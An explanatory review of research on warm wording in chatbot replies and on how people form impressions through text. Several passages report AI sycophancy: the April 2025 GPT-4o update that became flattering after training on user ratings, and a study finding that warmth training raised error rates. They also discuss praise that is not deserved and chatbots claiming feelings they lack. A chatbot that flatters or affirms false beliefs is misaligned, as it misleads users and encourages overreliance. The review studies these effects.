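# Warm language in chatbot text: its effects on reliance, intimacy and the acceptance of flattery

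## Chatbots as text-only conversation partners

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, usually in writing. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models and answer in fluent prose. Developers can vary the affective style of that prose, which is its emotional tone as distinct from its information. Many chatbots now write warmly, with greetings, praise, sympathy and emoji. Since the 1970s, psychologists and communication researchers have studied how people judge one another and grow close through writing alone. Their theories offer some grounds for predicting how a warm style affects readers.

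Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. A neutral reply might be: "Yes. Air pressure falls with altitude, and at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, so pasta takes longer to cook." A warm one might be: "What a great question! Yes, it does. Air pressure falls with altitude, so at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C and your pasta will need a little longer. Enjoy your dinner up there, you've earned it!" Both give the same facts, but the warm reply might lead the reader to trust the figure more, to like the chatbot and come back later to discuss something more personal, or to believe that the question really was a great one. It might also have no effect, if the reader skips the pleasantries and reads only the number.

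ChatGPT users can compare warmer and cooler replies themselves, using a menu that sets the chatbot's warmth to more, less or default. OpenAI announced the menu on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives sample replies to a request for job interview tips. The warmer one opens with "You've got this", and its tips are to prepare a few strong stories, practise out loud and be curious about the team. The cooler one lists company research, practised answers, relevant examples, questions about the role and a check of the logistics. OpenAI says the cooler setting changes the tone but not the length or completeness, yet the warm sample omits the company research and the logistics. OpenAI doesn't present the samples as data, but they show a difficulty for any study of warm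 language. Two replies that differ in warmth can easily differ in content too, and a reader may be reacting to either.

### How a chatbot gets its tone

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given some text, it computes how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. To write a reply, the program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first set the values by training the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of human writing. At that stage it can continue a legal notice or a love letter, but it has no consistent style of its own.

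A chatbot's manner comes from further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on selected examples of good replies, written by people or by other models, and its own replies come to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical values so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

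Training on user ratings can change a chatbot's tone without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had been trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was so sycophantic that the company began to withdraw it after three days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that the ratings had probably amplified it because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. If users give a thumbs-up slightly more often to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings makes agreement more common, even if no one instructs the model to flatter.

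Developers can also aim for warmth directly, with little or no training. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite the 3,667 chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. The models' scores on a measure of perceived warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. A written instruction placed before the conversation can also produce warmer replies, without any training.

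### Text as a lean channel

Whatever its tone, a written reply reaches the reader through a lean channel, which carries few cues besides words and no face, voice or gesture. Early theorists thought this made text poorly suited to anything personal.

In 1976 the British researchers John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie proposed social presence theory. Social presence is how much another person, and one's relationship with that person, stands out in an interaction. Short and his colleagues treated it as a property of the medium. Media differ in how much they transmit of facial expression, gaze direction, posture, dress and tone of voice, and the fewer of these a medium carries, the less attention its users pay to the other person's presence. Other researchers soon applied the idea to messages typed on computers. According to Walther and Burgoon's *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated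 Interaction* (1992), these researchers reasoned that people convey their feelings about each other mainly by nonverbal means, so exchanges in a medium without those means should be unemotional and task-centred.

Media richness theory started from the needs of managers and reached a similar ranking. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguished two problems that information can solve. Uncertainty is the lack of an answer to a clear question, such as why clerical staff are leaving, and a survey can reduce it. Equivocality is the presence of several conflicting interpretations, as when managers debate whether to buy another company, and more data may not help because nobody is sure what to ask. Equivocal matters call for a rich medium, one that can change people's understanding quickly. Daft and Lengel ranked face-to-face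 talk as the richest, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents and, last, tables of numbers. They attributed the differences to how fast feedback comes, how many cues and channels the medium uses, how personal it is, and how varied its language can be. They considered lean media effective for messages that both sides already understand.

The question about boiling water is of that kind, so text suits it under media richness theory. A question about whether to leave a marriage is highly equivocal, and under the theory it calls for a conversation in person. Yet people type such questions to chatbots. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much a year earlier. A chatbot also fits awkwardly into the 1986 ranking because it has three of Daft and Lengel's four marks of richness.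 It replies within seconds, adapts to the individual and uses ordinary language, but it lacks cues beyond the words. Paper memos combined few cues with slow feedback, so there was no reason to separate the two in the ranking.

Everyday experience had already cast doubt on the view that text is impersonal. Pen friends had kept up close friendships by letter for generations, and in the 1980s people on electronic bulletin boards made friends with correspondents they had never seen. Walther and Burgoon review studies of people using such systems in ordinary life, which found more social and emotional content than laboratory experiments had. Walther and Burgoon suspected that the experiments' time limits explained the difference. Typing is slower than talking, so people who type exchange fewer messages in a short experiment and have less chance to get acquainted. In studies without time limits,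 groups working by computer exchanged as many messages as groups meeting in person.

The same research that described computer messages as impersonal also reported a good deal of "flaming", meaning swearing and hostile, intense language. If text could convey anger, it could presumably convey affection too. Writers can express in text what a face or voice would otherwise convey, for example by typing "hmmm" or using a first name, and later theories of text communication start from this adaptation.

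### Warmth, competence and intent

Research on how people judge each other offers the most developed account of what a reader would conclude from friendly words. In a 2007 review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, the social psychologists Fiske, Cuddy and Glick argue that two dimensions, warmth and competence, account for most of these judgements. Warmth covers traits that bear on someone's intentions, such as friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence covers traits that bear on ability, such as intelligence, skill and efficacy. In one line of studies they cite, the two dimensions explained 82 per cent of the variation in how people perceived everyday social behaviour.

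Their stereotype content model applies the same two dimensions to social groups. In every society that they and their colleagues had studied, people saw the rich as competent but not warm, and the old as warm but not competent. Ratings of warmth and competence often move in opposite directions for groups, but for individuals they have a modest positive correlation, known as the halo effect. A warm reply could therefore raise or lower a reader's opinion of a chatbot's ability, which may depend on whether the reader sees the chatbot as an individual or as an example of a type.

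People usually judge warmth before competence. They recognise words for warm traits faster than words for competent ones, and after seeing a face for a tenth of a second they judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. Fiske and colleagues explain that a stranger's intentions affect everyone nearby, while the stranger's abilities mostly benefit the stranger, so it makes sense to find out whether someone is friend or foe before asking how capable they are. Perceived intent also changes how people interpret ability. In a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch, students formed impressions from lists of traits, and an intelligent person came across as wise if described as warm but sly if described as cold.

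People usually read friendliness as a sign of good intent, but it is a weak sign because anyone can produce it at will. Observers know that manners depend on circumstances. As Fiske and colleagues put it, "even evil people can be nice when it matters to them". One mean act can undo an impression of warmth built up by many kind acts, while a few kind acts do little to change the impression that someone is mean. Competence works the other way round because people assume that nobody can fake it for long. A brilliant professor can forget appointments and still be seen as brilliant.

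The case for discounting friendly language looks even stronger for a chatbot. A friendly phrase reflects how developers trained the model, or which option a user picked from a menu, and is weak evidence of any motive behind the particular answer. Whether readers actually discount it is an empirical question. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. By that definition, warmth depends on what readers conclude, so a model can be warm whether or not it has intentions.

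### What warmth might change for the user

Reliance means acting on a system's advice or adopting its answer. It becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong. Warm wording could increase both if readers stop checking answers because the chatbot seems well-meaning, since a well-meaning source can still be wrong. A mistake about cooking at high altitude may only leave pasta undercooked, but people also ask chatbots about drug doses and tax deadlines, where mistakes can be more serious.

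Warmth may also affect how close a user feels. Perceived intimacy is a person's sense of being close to and understood by any partner, and it can arise in a single evening. Attachment is a lasting bond in which someone seeks the partner out, turns to it for comfort and is distressed at losing it. A lonely person may get real comfort from either. Attachment is particularly risky when a company owns the partner, because the company can change it at short notice. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update with an earlier version in about 24 hours. It had good reasons, and its account of the episode lists emotional over-reliance among the possible safety concerns.

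Flattery is praise given without regard to whether it is deserved. "What a great question!" is a harmless example, but a user who is told that a business plan is brilliant, and takes the praise as an assessment, may put savings into it. Flattery is easy to confuse with sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong, but a model can confirm a false belief in a dry tone or contradict someone kindly. The effects of warm words and of agreement on readers must therefore be measured separately, and neither measurement can establish whether training a model for warmth makes it less accurate.

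### How studies measure a difference

People who choose the warm setting probably differ from people who do not. They may be lonelier, or already fond of the chatbot, so comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the wording. A randomised experiment avoids this by letting chance decide who reads which version. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so any later difference between them beyond what chance would produce comes from the versions. But if the warm version also leaves out a piece of advice, that omission may contribute to the difference along with the wording.

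Suppose that 40 of 100 people accept a wrong answer in neutral wording and 50 of 100 accept it in warm wording. The difference is 10 percentage points, or a relative increase of 25 per cent, because 10 is a quarter of 40. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not, so the odds of acceptance are 40/60, or 0.67, for neutral wording and 50/50, or 1, for warm wording. Dividing the warm odds by the neutral odds gives an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

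Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates them while holding other factors constant. Its coefficients are the natural logarithms of odds ratios. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the same factual questions to their warm models and to the originals, the coefficient for warmth training was 0.4266. That corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.4266, or about 1.53, for a wrong answer, and on average to 7.43 percentage points more errors. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent depending on the task, and the same odds ratio works out differently along that range:

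| Errors before | Errors after, at an odds ratio of 1.53 | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.0% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 27.7% | 7.7 | 38% |
| 35% | 45.2% | 10.2 | 29% |

An odds ratio of 1.53 means about 53 per cent more errors only when errors are rare. When errors are common, reading it that way greatly overstates the increase.

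## What makes a piece of text warm

Studies that compare warm chatbot replies with neutral ones have used different features to create what they call warmth. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave their warm chatbot greetings, praise and emoji. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models towards expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal language and validation. Findings about one set of features may not hold for the other, because a reader may dismiss an emoji as house style but take a sentence of sympathy seriously.

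A warmth marker is a feature of wording that leads readers to infer friendliness or good intent. Most warmth markers in chatbot text fall into seven kinds. Suppose a user types, "My orchid has dropped all its flowers. Have I killed it?" A plain, correct answer would be, "Probably not. Moth orchids drop their flowers after blooming. If the leaves are firm and green, the plant is alive." Each row of the table adds one kind of marker to that answer.

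| Kind of marker | What changes in the answer |
|---|---|
| Decoration | It opens with "Hi there!", and ends "the plant is alive! 🌱" |
| Praise | It adds "You were smart to ask before throwing it out." |
| Inclusive and informal wording | The last sentence becomes "Let's check the leaves: if they're firm and green, we're fine." |
| Empathy and validation | It adds "It's worrying to see a plant go bare, and anyone would wonder." |
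| Claimed feelings or experiences | It adds "I felt awful when mine went bare." |
| Self-disclosure | It adds "I should admit that I've never kept a plant." |
| Invitation to continue | It adds "How do the leaves look? Tell me and I'll suggest what to do next." |

Some of these additions can be false, though greetings and emoji make no claims. Praise may be undeserved, and empathy is a guess about the user's feelings that may be wrong. Disclosures can also be false. "I felt awful when mine went bare", written about an orchid, is untrue from any chatbot because chatbots don't own orchids, while "I've never kept a plant" is true. Invitations to keep talking may lengthen a conversation even if they don't improve the user's opinion of the chatbot. Inclusive wording is the hardest to add without changing the meaning because it alters the sentences that state the facts, as when "the plant is alive"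 becomes "we're fine", which promises slightly more.

Some evidence suggests that readers respond differently to a chatbot that recognises their feelings than to one that claims to share them. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to vary cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling, which in a chatbot's text amounts to claiming one) separately. The 57 people in this part of the study rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. Raising either form of empathy from its lowest to its highest level made the chatbot seem more human, by between a third and half a point. Cognitive empathy also raised its rated usefulness by 0.87 points, but affective empathy had no detectable effect on that rating. The participants were mostly students of about 20, so the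 size of the difference may not carry over to other users.

### Why such wording comes across as friendly

Two older theories of how people use language explain most of the table. The psychologists Morton Wiener and Albert Mehrabian described the first, verbal immediacy, in *Language Within Language* (1968). It is the degree to which wording places a speaker close to the listener or the subject. "We should look at these leaves" is more immediate than "someone should look at those leaves", although the advice is the same. Pronouns, verb tense and the choice between "this" and "that" all change the apparent distance. Wiener and Mehrabian argued that people choose closer forms for things and people they like, so a listener can infer liking from grammar. The theory accounts well for inclusive and informal wording, and it attributes part of a text's warmth to small words that an editor would hardly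 notice.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) offers an explanation of why praise and sympathy seem warm. It starts with "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be free of impositions. Speakers use positive politeness to serve the wish to be liked. They notice the other person's interests, exaggerate approval or sympathy, use the vocabulary of a shared group, make jokes and treat the two of them as partners in a task. Negative politeness serves the wish to be left alone, through apologies, hedges and formality. Few recipients would call it warm when a tax office writes "We regret any inconvenience this request may cause", which is an example of negative politeness.

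Brown and Levinson's list of positive politeness strategies includes seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement. Agreeing, then, is one of the ordinary ways people show friendliness. This makes warmth and agreement hard to separate in a language model, which learned both from human writing.

### Agreement, personalisation, length and human-likeness

A chatbot can agree coldly or disagree warmly. If the orchid's owner plans to move it into garden soil, which would rot its roots, the chatbot can say, "I can see why you'd think so, since most houseplants love soil, but orchids do much better in bark!" Validation is harder to distinguish from agreement. "It makes sense that you're worried" accepts a feeling, while "you're right to be worried" endorses a belief about the plant. An experimenter who asks a model for validating language may get both, and will then be measuring some sycophancy along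 with the warmth.

Personalisation means using facts about the user, which a chatbot can do without a warm tone. Yazan and colleagues varied personalisation and warmth separately in an experiment with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to a chatbot about the budget for a fictional flood barrier. For half of them, the chatbot tied its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies, with the line "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the field. In the neutral style, personalisation alone raised the chatbot's rated warmth from 4.24 to 4.73 on a seven-point scale. Greetings, praise and emoji without personalisation raised it to 5.37, and combining the two raised it to 5.46. Readers apparently find it somewhat friendly to be addressed as individuals, but personalisation adds little when the text is already warm.

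Warm text need not be longer, even though pleasantries add words. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues wrote replies averaging 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models. Yazan and colleagues gave their chatbot a fixed template, and without personalisation its answers averaged about 98 words in both the warm and neutral styles. Their warm answers were easier to read, averaging 33.9 on the Flesch scale against 26.4 for the neutral ones. The scale is based on the length of sentences and words, and easier text scores higher. The gap also appeared inside the bullet points, which carried the same arguments in both styles, so telling the model to add greetings, praise and emoji had evidently made the rest of its prose easier to read too.

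Warmth is different from human-likeness, the impression that a person wrote the text. A personal insult sounds human but is not warm, and a sign that wishes travellers a lovely day is warm without suggesting that anyone is there. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) scored chatbot replies for both qualities and found a correlation of 0.45, which means that each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Human-likeness correlated much more strongly, at 0.87, with social closeness, the degree to which a text reads as if a friend or partner wrote it rather than a stranger.

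The same paper gives a series of increasingly human-sounding answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. The first is "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" and the last is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." The last version adds a friendly opening, a first-person speaker and some doubt. If readers trusted it less, the doubt alone could explain it. Warmth does seem to contribute to human-likeness, though. When Kadambi and colleagues raised a chatbot's warmth from minimal to maximal, people rated it 1.3 points more human-like on a seven-point scale. Raising its competence made no detectable difference to that rating.

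### Hard cases

Suppose a user mentions cleaning the bath with bleach and vinegar, and the chatbot replies, "Stop. That mixture gives off chlorine gas. Leave the room and get fresh air." The reply is curt and contains none of the seven kinds of marker. Many readers would still conclude that it was meant to protect them, judging by its content, which serves the user's interest, rather than its tone. A count of markers would class the reply as cold, while a reader asked whether it was well meant might rate it near the top of the scale. Both results would be correct, because the count describes the text and the rating describes the reader's judgement. If a worried friend had sent the same message, the friend's actual concern would be a separate fact that no measurement of the wording could establish.

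A chatbot's reply can be warm even when its advice is wrong. "Don't worry! Orchids adore garden soil, so pop it in the flower bed! 🌸" is warm, though following it will probably kill the plant. The definition used here leaves accuracy out, even though real kindness arguably includes getting things right. If wrong answers could never count as warm, nobody could ask whether warmth leads people to accept them. The timing of a rating also matters, because the same user might call the reply friendly on the day and careless a month later.

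Context can cancel or reverse the usual effect of a marker of warmth. For example, "Great job :)" is likely to hurt someone who has just broken a vase.

### How researchers measure warmth

Warmth depends on what readers conclude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask them. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment rated how far they agreed that the chatbot's answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. Their ratings on the four items were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. But the warning about chlorine gas, though well-meant, would presumably score badly on enthusiasm. *The Dark Side of a Smiley* (Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef, 2018) used a different scale in its first experiment. It asked whether the writer of an email seemed nice, positive and honest, and whether the participant could share personal problems and hopes with that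 person. Two studies can therefore both report a rise in "warmth" when one measured a cheerful tone and the other a willingness to confide. Ratings also have no natural zero, and participants in the flood-barrier experiment placed even the neutral chatbot above the middle of the scale.

Counting words takes much less work. The best-known program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has lists of words for categories such as personal pronouns and positive tone, and calculates how much of a text falls into each. Anyone can check exactly which words produced a score. But the lists take little account of context. For example, "You won't be happy with this" contains a personal pronoun and a positive adjective but offers no comfort.

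Cheng and colleagues built a score that takes whole passages into account. They use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to estimate how probable a text is after different introductions. The warm introductions are "The friend said" and the same phrase with lover, mentor or idol. The cold ones use stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator. If P₊ is the summed probability for the warm set and P₋ the sum for the cold set, the warmth of a text s is

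T(s) = log(P₊(s) / P₋(s)).

A text that is equally probable after both sets of introductions scores 0. One that is 1.2 times as probable after the warm introductions scores ln 1.2, or 0.18, and one that is half as probable scores −0.69. Ibrahim and colleagues used this score to track their models' warmth during training because people could not have rated thousands of replies by hand at every stage.

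The score agrees with human judgement on average, though the test was small. Four students who knew the project labelled 60 chatbot replies and 60 web texts as warm or cold. They agreed moderately well with one another, and the texts they called warm had higher scores. Cheng and colleagues also used LIWC to compare the highest-scoring texts with the lowest. The highest-scoring texts had more personal pronouns, especially "you", more positive words, and fewer articles and long words. Much of this resembles Wiener and Mehrabian's immediacy, so a chatty but indifferent text could score well.

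The score is also based on only the first 300 characters of a text, which would be about 40 per cent of an average reply from the warm models. That would include any greeting but probably miss a friendly last line. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs, and the raters found the warm models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

### Emoticons and emoji

Researchers have studied smileys in isolation more than most other markers of warmth, at first in messages between people. In 2001 Walther and D'Addario tested how three common emoticons changed the interpretation of messages. The words affected interpretation more than the emoticons did. They also found a negativity effect: any negative element, whether a word or an emoticon, made the message seem more negative. A smiley would therefore do little to soften an unkind sentence.

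Emoticons can change how readers interpret a message. In an experiment with 105 secondary school students, *Emoticons and online message interpretation* (2008) found that emoticons strengthened the message they accompanied, and that an emoticon at odds with the words could create ambiguity or sarcasm. Dresner and Herring argue that many smileys show how the writer intends the words rather than express emotion. For example, someone who writes "I need that file today :)" is probably softening a demand, not reporting happiness.

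Glikson and colleagues tested whether a smiley has the same effect as a smile. In their first experiment, 203 students in Amsterdam judged a new teammate from either a photograph or a short email. Students rated the teammate warmer and more competent when the photograph showed a smile rather than a neutral expression, but two smileys in the email had a different effect. The researchers used two because 14 per cent of people in a pilot study had overlooked a single one. The second experiment repeated the email test with 90 people of 29 nationalities, and the third varied whether a new employee was asking about a staff meeting or a social gathering. All ratings are on seven-point scales.

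| Email | Warmth, without and with smileys | Competence, without and with smileys |
|---|---|---|
| New teammate, students | 4.37, 4.74 | 5.45, 4.94 |
| New teammate, international sample | 4.28, 4.36 | 5.10, 4.79 |
| Staff meeting | 5.82, 5.64 | 5.64, 4.91 |
| Social gathering | 5.38, 6.06 | 4.98, 5.02 |

Smileys clearly lowered the writer's perceived competence in every case except the social gathering, the only one where they clearly raised perceived warmth. The gain in warmth among the students just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the second experiment, participants also replied to the email, writing an average of 35 words when it had smileys and 46 when it didn't. Glikson and colleagues concluded that smileys in formal messages make a writer seem less competent and no warmer, because readers find them inappropriate.

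Half of that conclusion has held up. The third experiment divided only 85 people among four emails, about 21 to each, which is too few to detect a modest gain in warmth. *The Dark Versus Bright Side of a Smiley* (2023) repeated it with 847 people. Smileys again made the sender seem less competent, but they also made the sender seem warmer, whether the email was formal or informal. The repeat found no support for the explanation based on appropriateness. It deserves more weight than the original because it had ten times the participants and its plan was registered in advance. A study of customer service staff reported by Marketing-Interactive also found that emoticons made employees seem warmer and less competent.

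Emoji may not carry the same penalty for a chatbot. In *The effect of non-facial emojis-text congruency on user satisfaction in chatbot interactions*, Pescatore and Farace (2025) tested emoji that show objects instead of faces, in one experiment about travel and another about healthcare. When the emoji matched the text, as a flower would in a message from a gardening assistant, users found the chatbot more competent and were more satisfied. The benefit shrank when the chatbot's language was very informal. Pescatore and Farace suggest that people may forgive an odd emoji from a human but see one from a chatbot as a design error. Their result doesn't contradict the email studies, because they tested whether an emoji fit the text, while the email studies compared smiling faces with no emoji.

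The user's purpose probably matters too. *Influence of the Use of Emojis by Chatbots on Interaction Satisfaction* reports differences in how customers responded to a chatbot's emoji, but not among those with utilitarian goals, who mainly want a task done. Other markers of warmth can work where emoji don't. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) compared two computer-support chatbots, one of which was sensitive to users' emotions. People rated that one more competent and trustworthy, but they felt no better afterwards than those who used the other. The flood-barrier experiment can't show how much emoji contribute to a warm style, because its chatbot always used them together with greetings and praise.

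## How people form impressions from text alone

The best-known theory of how people get to know each other in writing is social information processing theory. The communication researcher Joseph Walther proposed it in 1992 to explain how people who meet through text can come to know and like each other as well as people who meet in person. Emoticons have only a minor role in the theory, although they have attracted many experiments and many readers took the theory to be about them. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, replies that what people write, and in what style, matters more. In 1996 he added the hyperpersonal model, which describes how relationships in text can become closer than comparable ones in person. Both theories are about people writing to other people, so applying them to chatbots requires further argument.

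### Social information processing theory

The theory assumes that people want to know what their partner is like, and usually want to get on with them, whatever medium connects them. Two new colleagues who can reach each other only by email will still wonder whether the other is patient, or likely to take the credit for joint work.

In text, people can't use voice, face or gesture, so they convey the same social information through wording and timing. Someone who would have nodded in person writes "exactly" or "I hadn't thought of that". Readers, in turn, infer a lot from small cues. Online daters whom Ellison and colleagues interviewed in 2006 described judging strangers by their spelling mistakes and the time of night at which they wrote.

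People get to know each other more slowly through text. In person, a listener can frown while the speaker is still talking, but a chat partner sees no response until the other person presses "send". Each exchange carries less information, so an impression takes more exchanges to form. Suppose a minute of text chat conveys a quarter as much about a partner as a minute of talk. After 20 minutes, two people chatting would know each other about as well as two people who had talked for five, so the time limits of the early experiments could have made text look impersonal. After two hours, they would know each other about as well as if they had talked for half an hour. They would catch up with a talking pair only if impressions level off, so that the second hour of talk adds less than the first. That seems a reasonable assumption for new acquaintances, but probably not for married couples.

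Walther is less definite about why text takes longer. One explanation is that messages carry less information, even in a continuous live chat. Another is that people leave hours or days between messages. Experiments with delayed messages and experiments with live chats repeated over several days have both supported the theory, but Walther concedes that it needs to be more precise on this point.

### Time and the prospect of meeting again

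In the most direct early test, Walther and Burgoon assigned 96 people to groups of three strangers, and each group completed three tasks over several weeks. Some groups met in person, while others used a computer conference, where members left messages for each other to read later. Over that time, relations in the computer groups became more positive on several measures and ended at about the level of the groups that met in person.

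People in a group that runs for weeks also expect to deal with each other again, which gives them a reason to learn about one another and be pleasant. In a second experiment, published in 1994, Walther assigned people to long or short partnerships in person, in live chat or through delayed messages. The length of the partnership affected expectations of future contact more in text than in person, and those expectations predicted several aspects of the relationship better than the medium did. People who meet in person may assume they'll see each other again anyway, while people who meet only through text may need to be told that they will. A single short chat between strangers therefore puts text at a disadvantage, because the partners have too little time to get acquainted and little reason to try.

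Liebman and Gergle's *It's (Not) Simply a Matter of Time* later separated the effect of a conversation's length from that of its cues by controlling the punctuation and emoticons that appeared in live instant-message conversations. People felt more affinity with their partner when conversations were longer and when they contained more of these cues, but the effect depended on whether the partners could see each other's cues.

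How people feel about text also depends on what other media they can use. In 2008 Walther and Bazarova gave some groups one medium and others two. Members of groups with one medium felt equally close whether they used chat, voice, video or face-to-face talk. When a group had two, members felt less close through the more limited one. This may explain why people at work, who can usually pick up a phone, often rate text the least satisfying option in surveys, while laboratory groups with only text get on well.

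### Words in place of gestures

If writers put into words what they would otherwise show with a face or voice, friendliness should be visible in the wording of a chat but not necessarily in that of a spoken conversation. Walther, Loh and Granka (2005) tested this in *Let me count the ways*. Pairs of people discussed a controversial issue in person or by live chat. Beforehand, the researchers privately asked one member of each pair to act either friendlier or less friendly towards the other, by any means they liked. The partner, who didn't know about this request, then rated how close and affectionate that person had seemed, and coders searched the recordings and transcripts for the behaviour behind the ratings.

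Partners picked up the friendliness equally well in person and in chat. In person, tone of voice had the most influence on their ratings, followed by movements of the face and body, and the words had no significant influence. In chat, several specific kinds of wording explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as voice and movement did in person. The experiment is good evidence for the theory's central mechanism because participants found ways to be friendly without being told how. But they had been told to be friendly, and people who merely feel friendly may express it less clearly.

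Agreement turned out to be one of the most effective ways to become likeable online. In a 2010 experiment by Walther and others, pairs of strangers discussed hamburgers online after one was privately told to make the other like or dislike them. The difference in liking was associated with how often that person agreed with their partner, including about the partner's favourite hamburger. Walther concludes that how likeable people make themselves online depends less on declaring affection than on whether they endorse or dispute the other person's opinions.

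### The hyperpersonal model

Social information processing theory predicts that text will eventually draw level with face-to-face talk, but some groups went past it. An early account on The WELL, a long-running online community, reports Walther's finding that online groups took longer to form relationships, which then became "even more intimate and sociable than those of face-to-face partners". He built the hyperpersonal model to explain results of this kind. The theories differ in what they predict for strangers who get to know each other only through text, compared with strangers who meet in person:

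| Theory | After a short exchange | After many exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Social presence theory | Less warmth in text | Still less warmth in text |
| Social information processing theory | Less developed relations in text | About equal |
| Hyperpersonal model | Can already be closer in text if the first clues are good | Can be much closer in text |

The model has four parts, corresponding to the sender, the receiver, the channel and the feedback between the two people.

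Senders present themselves selectively in text. They can leave out their appearance, blushes and habit of interrupting, and mention only what they want known. In *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, Scott and Fullwood (2020) cite an experiment in which people who could answer in their own time talked about more interesting things than people who had to answer at once. They also report that people with low self-esteem preferred email to a face-to-face meeting for risky requests, such as asking for a pay rise. Selective presentation can also change how senders see themselves. In 2008 Gonzales and Hancock asked people to write about themselves as if they were extraverts or introverts. Those who posted their answers to a blog later described their own personalities as closer to the part they had played than those who had written in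 private.

Receivers use the clues they have to guess at what they can't see, such as a partner's face or manner, and if the first clues are good the guesses tend to be flattering. In the 1996 version of the model, this idealisation depended on a shared group identity, as when two strangers discover that they support the same football team. Walther (1997), in *Group and Interpersonal Effects in International Computer-Mediated Collaboration*, tested the role of such an identity with partners from institutions in two countries, and found that some combinations of identity and length of partnership gave systematically better results than others. He later allowed other starting points, such as a personality stereotype or a vague resemblance to someone the receiver already knows. The broader version is more realistic but harder to refute, since almost any first impression could now set off idealisation.

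Text helps writers by giving them time to compose and edit, and by sparing them the effort of watching a partner's face and controlling their own. To study this editing, Walther led students to believe they were about to join an online discussion with a distinguished professor, another college student or a rather unappealing high school student. Software recorded every deletion and insertion. In general, students edited more for more desirable partners, and raters found the more heavily edited messages more affectionate. But the students didn't spend longer on these messages or report thinking harder about them. One exception to the pattern was that men edited more and showed more affection when writing to a male high school student than to a male peer or professor.

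When people expect a partner to be charming, they treat the partner accordingly and the partner responds in kind, which psychologists call behavioural confirmation. In a 1977 experiment, men talked by telephone to women after seeing a photograph that supposedly showed their partner but actually showed someone else. The photograph changed how the men behaved and how the women came across to outside raters who heard only the recordings. Feedback also seems to strengthen self-presentation in text. When Walther and others repeated the blog experiment in 2011, people who received a response confirming their performance as an extravert or introvert shifted further towards that trait.

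### How the parts reinforce each other

Suppose Nadia asks on a cycling forum why her chain squeaks. Piet, who has answered this question many times, types "search the archive", then deletes it. He writes instead that his own chain squeaked for a month before he learned to wipe it dry before oiling it. Because he could edit his reply before posting it, Nadia sees a modest, amusing story and none of his irritation.

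Nadia has read only one kind reply from Piet on a forum, and she concludes from it that he's a patient man. She doesn't know that he's impatient in traffic. She thanks him for taking the trouble and adds that most people on forums are rude to beginners. Piet is pleased and wants to live up to her impression of him, so he answers her next question with even more care and asks how her first long ride went. Nadia now has more evidence of his patience, which her own thanks helped to produce.

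After a few weeks, Nadia and Piet may like each other more than they would have if they had met at the counter of a bicycle shop, where Piet would probably have sighed. Neither has lied, and Piet did write his messages patiently, but their patience tells Nadia little about how he behaves when he can't edit. The same feedback can also make people dislike each other. If Piet had sent his first draft, Nadia might have taken him for a snob and replied curtly, and his next message would probably have confirmed her view.

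### Narrower but stronger impressions

If readers fill gaps in this way, their impressions should rest on less information but be no weaker. In *Impression Formation in Computer-Mediated Communication Revisited*, Hancock and Dunham (2001) had pairs talk either in person or by live text chat and then rate each other's personalities. The researchers measured the breadth of each impression (how much of the partner's personality it covered) and its intensity (how strong the judgements were). Impressions from text were narrower but more intense. For example, someone might be unable to tell whether a chat partner was tidy or anxious, yet feel certain that the partner was extremely outgoing.

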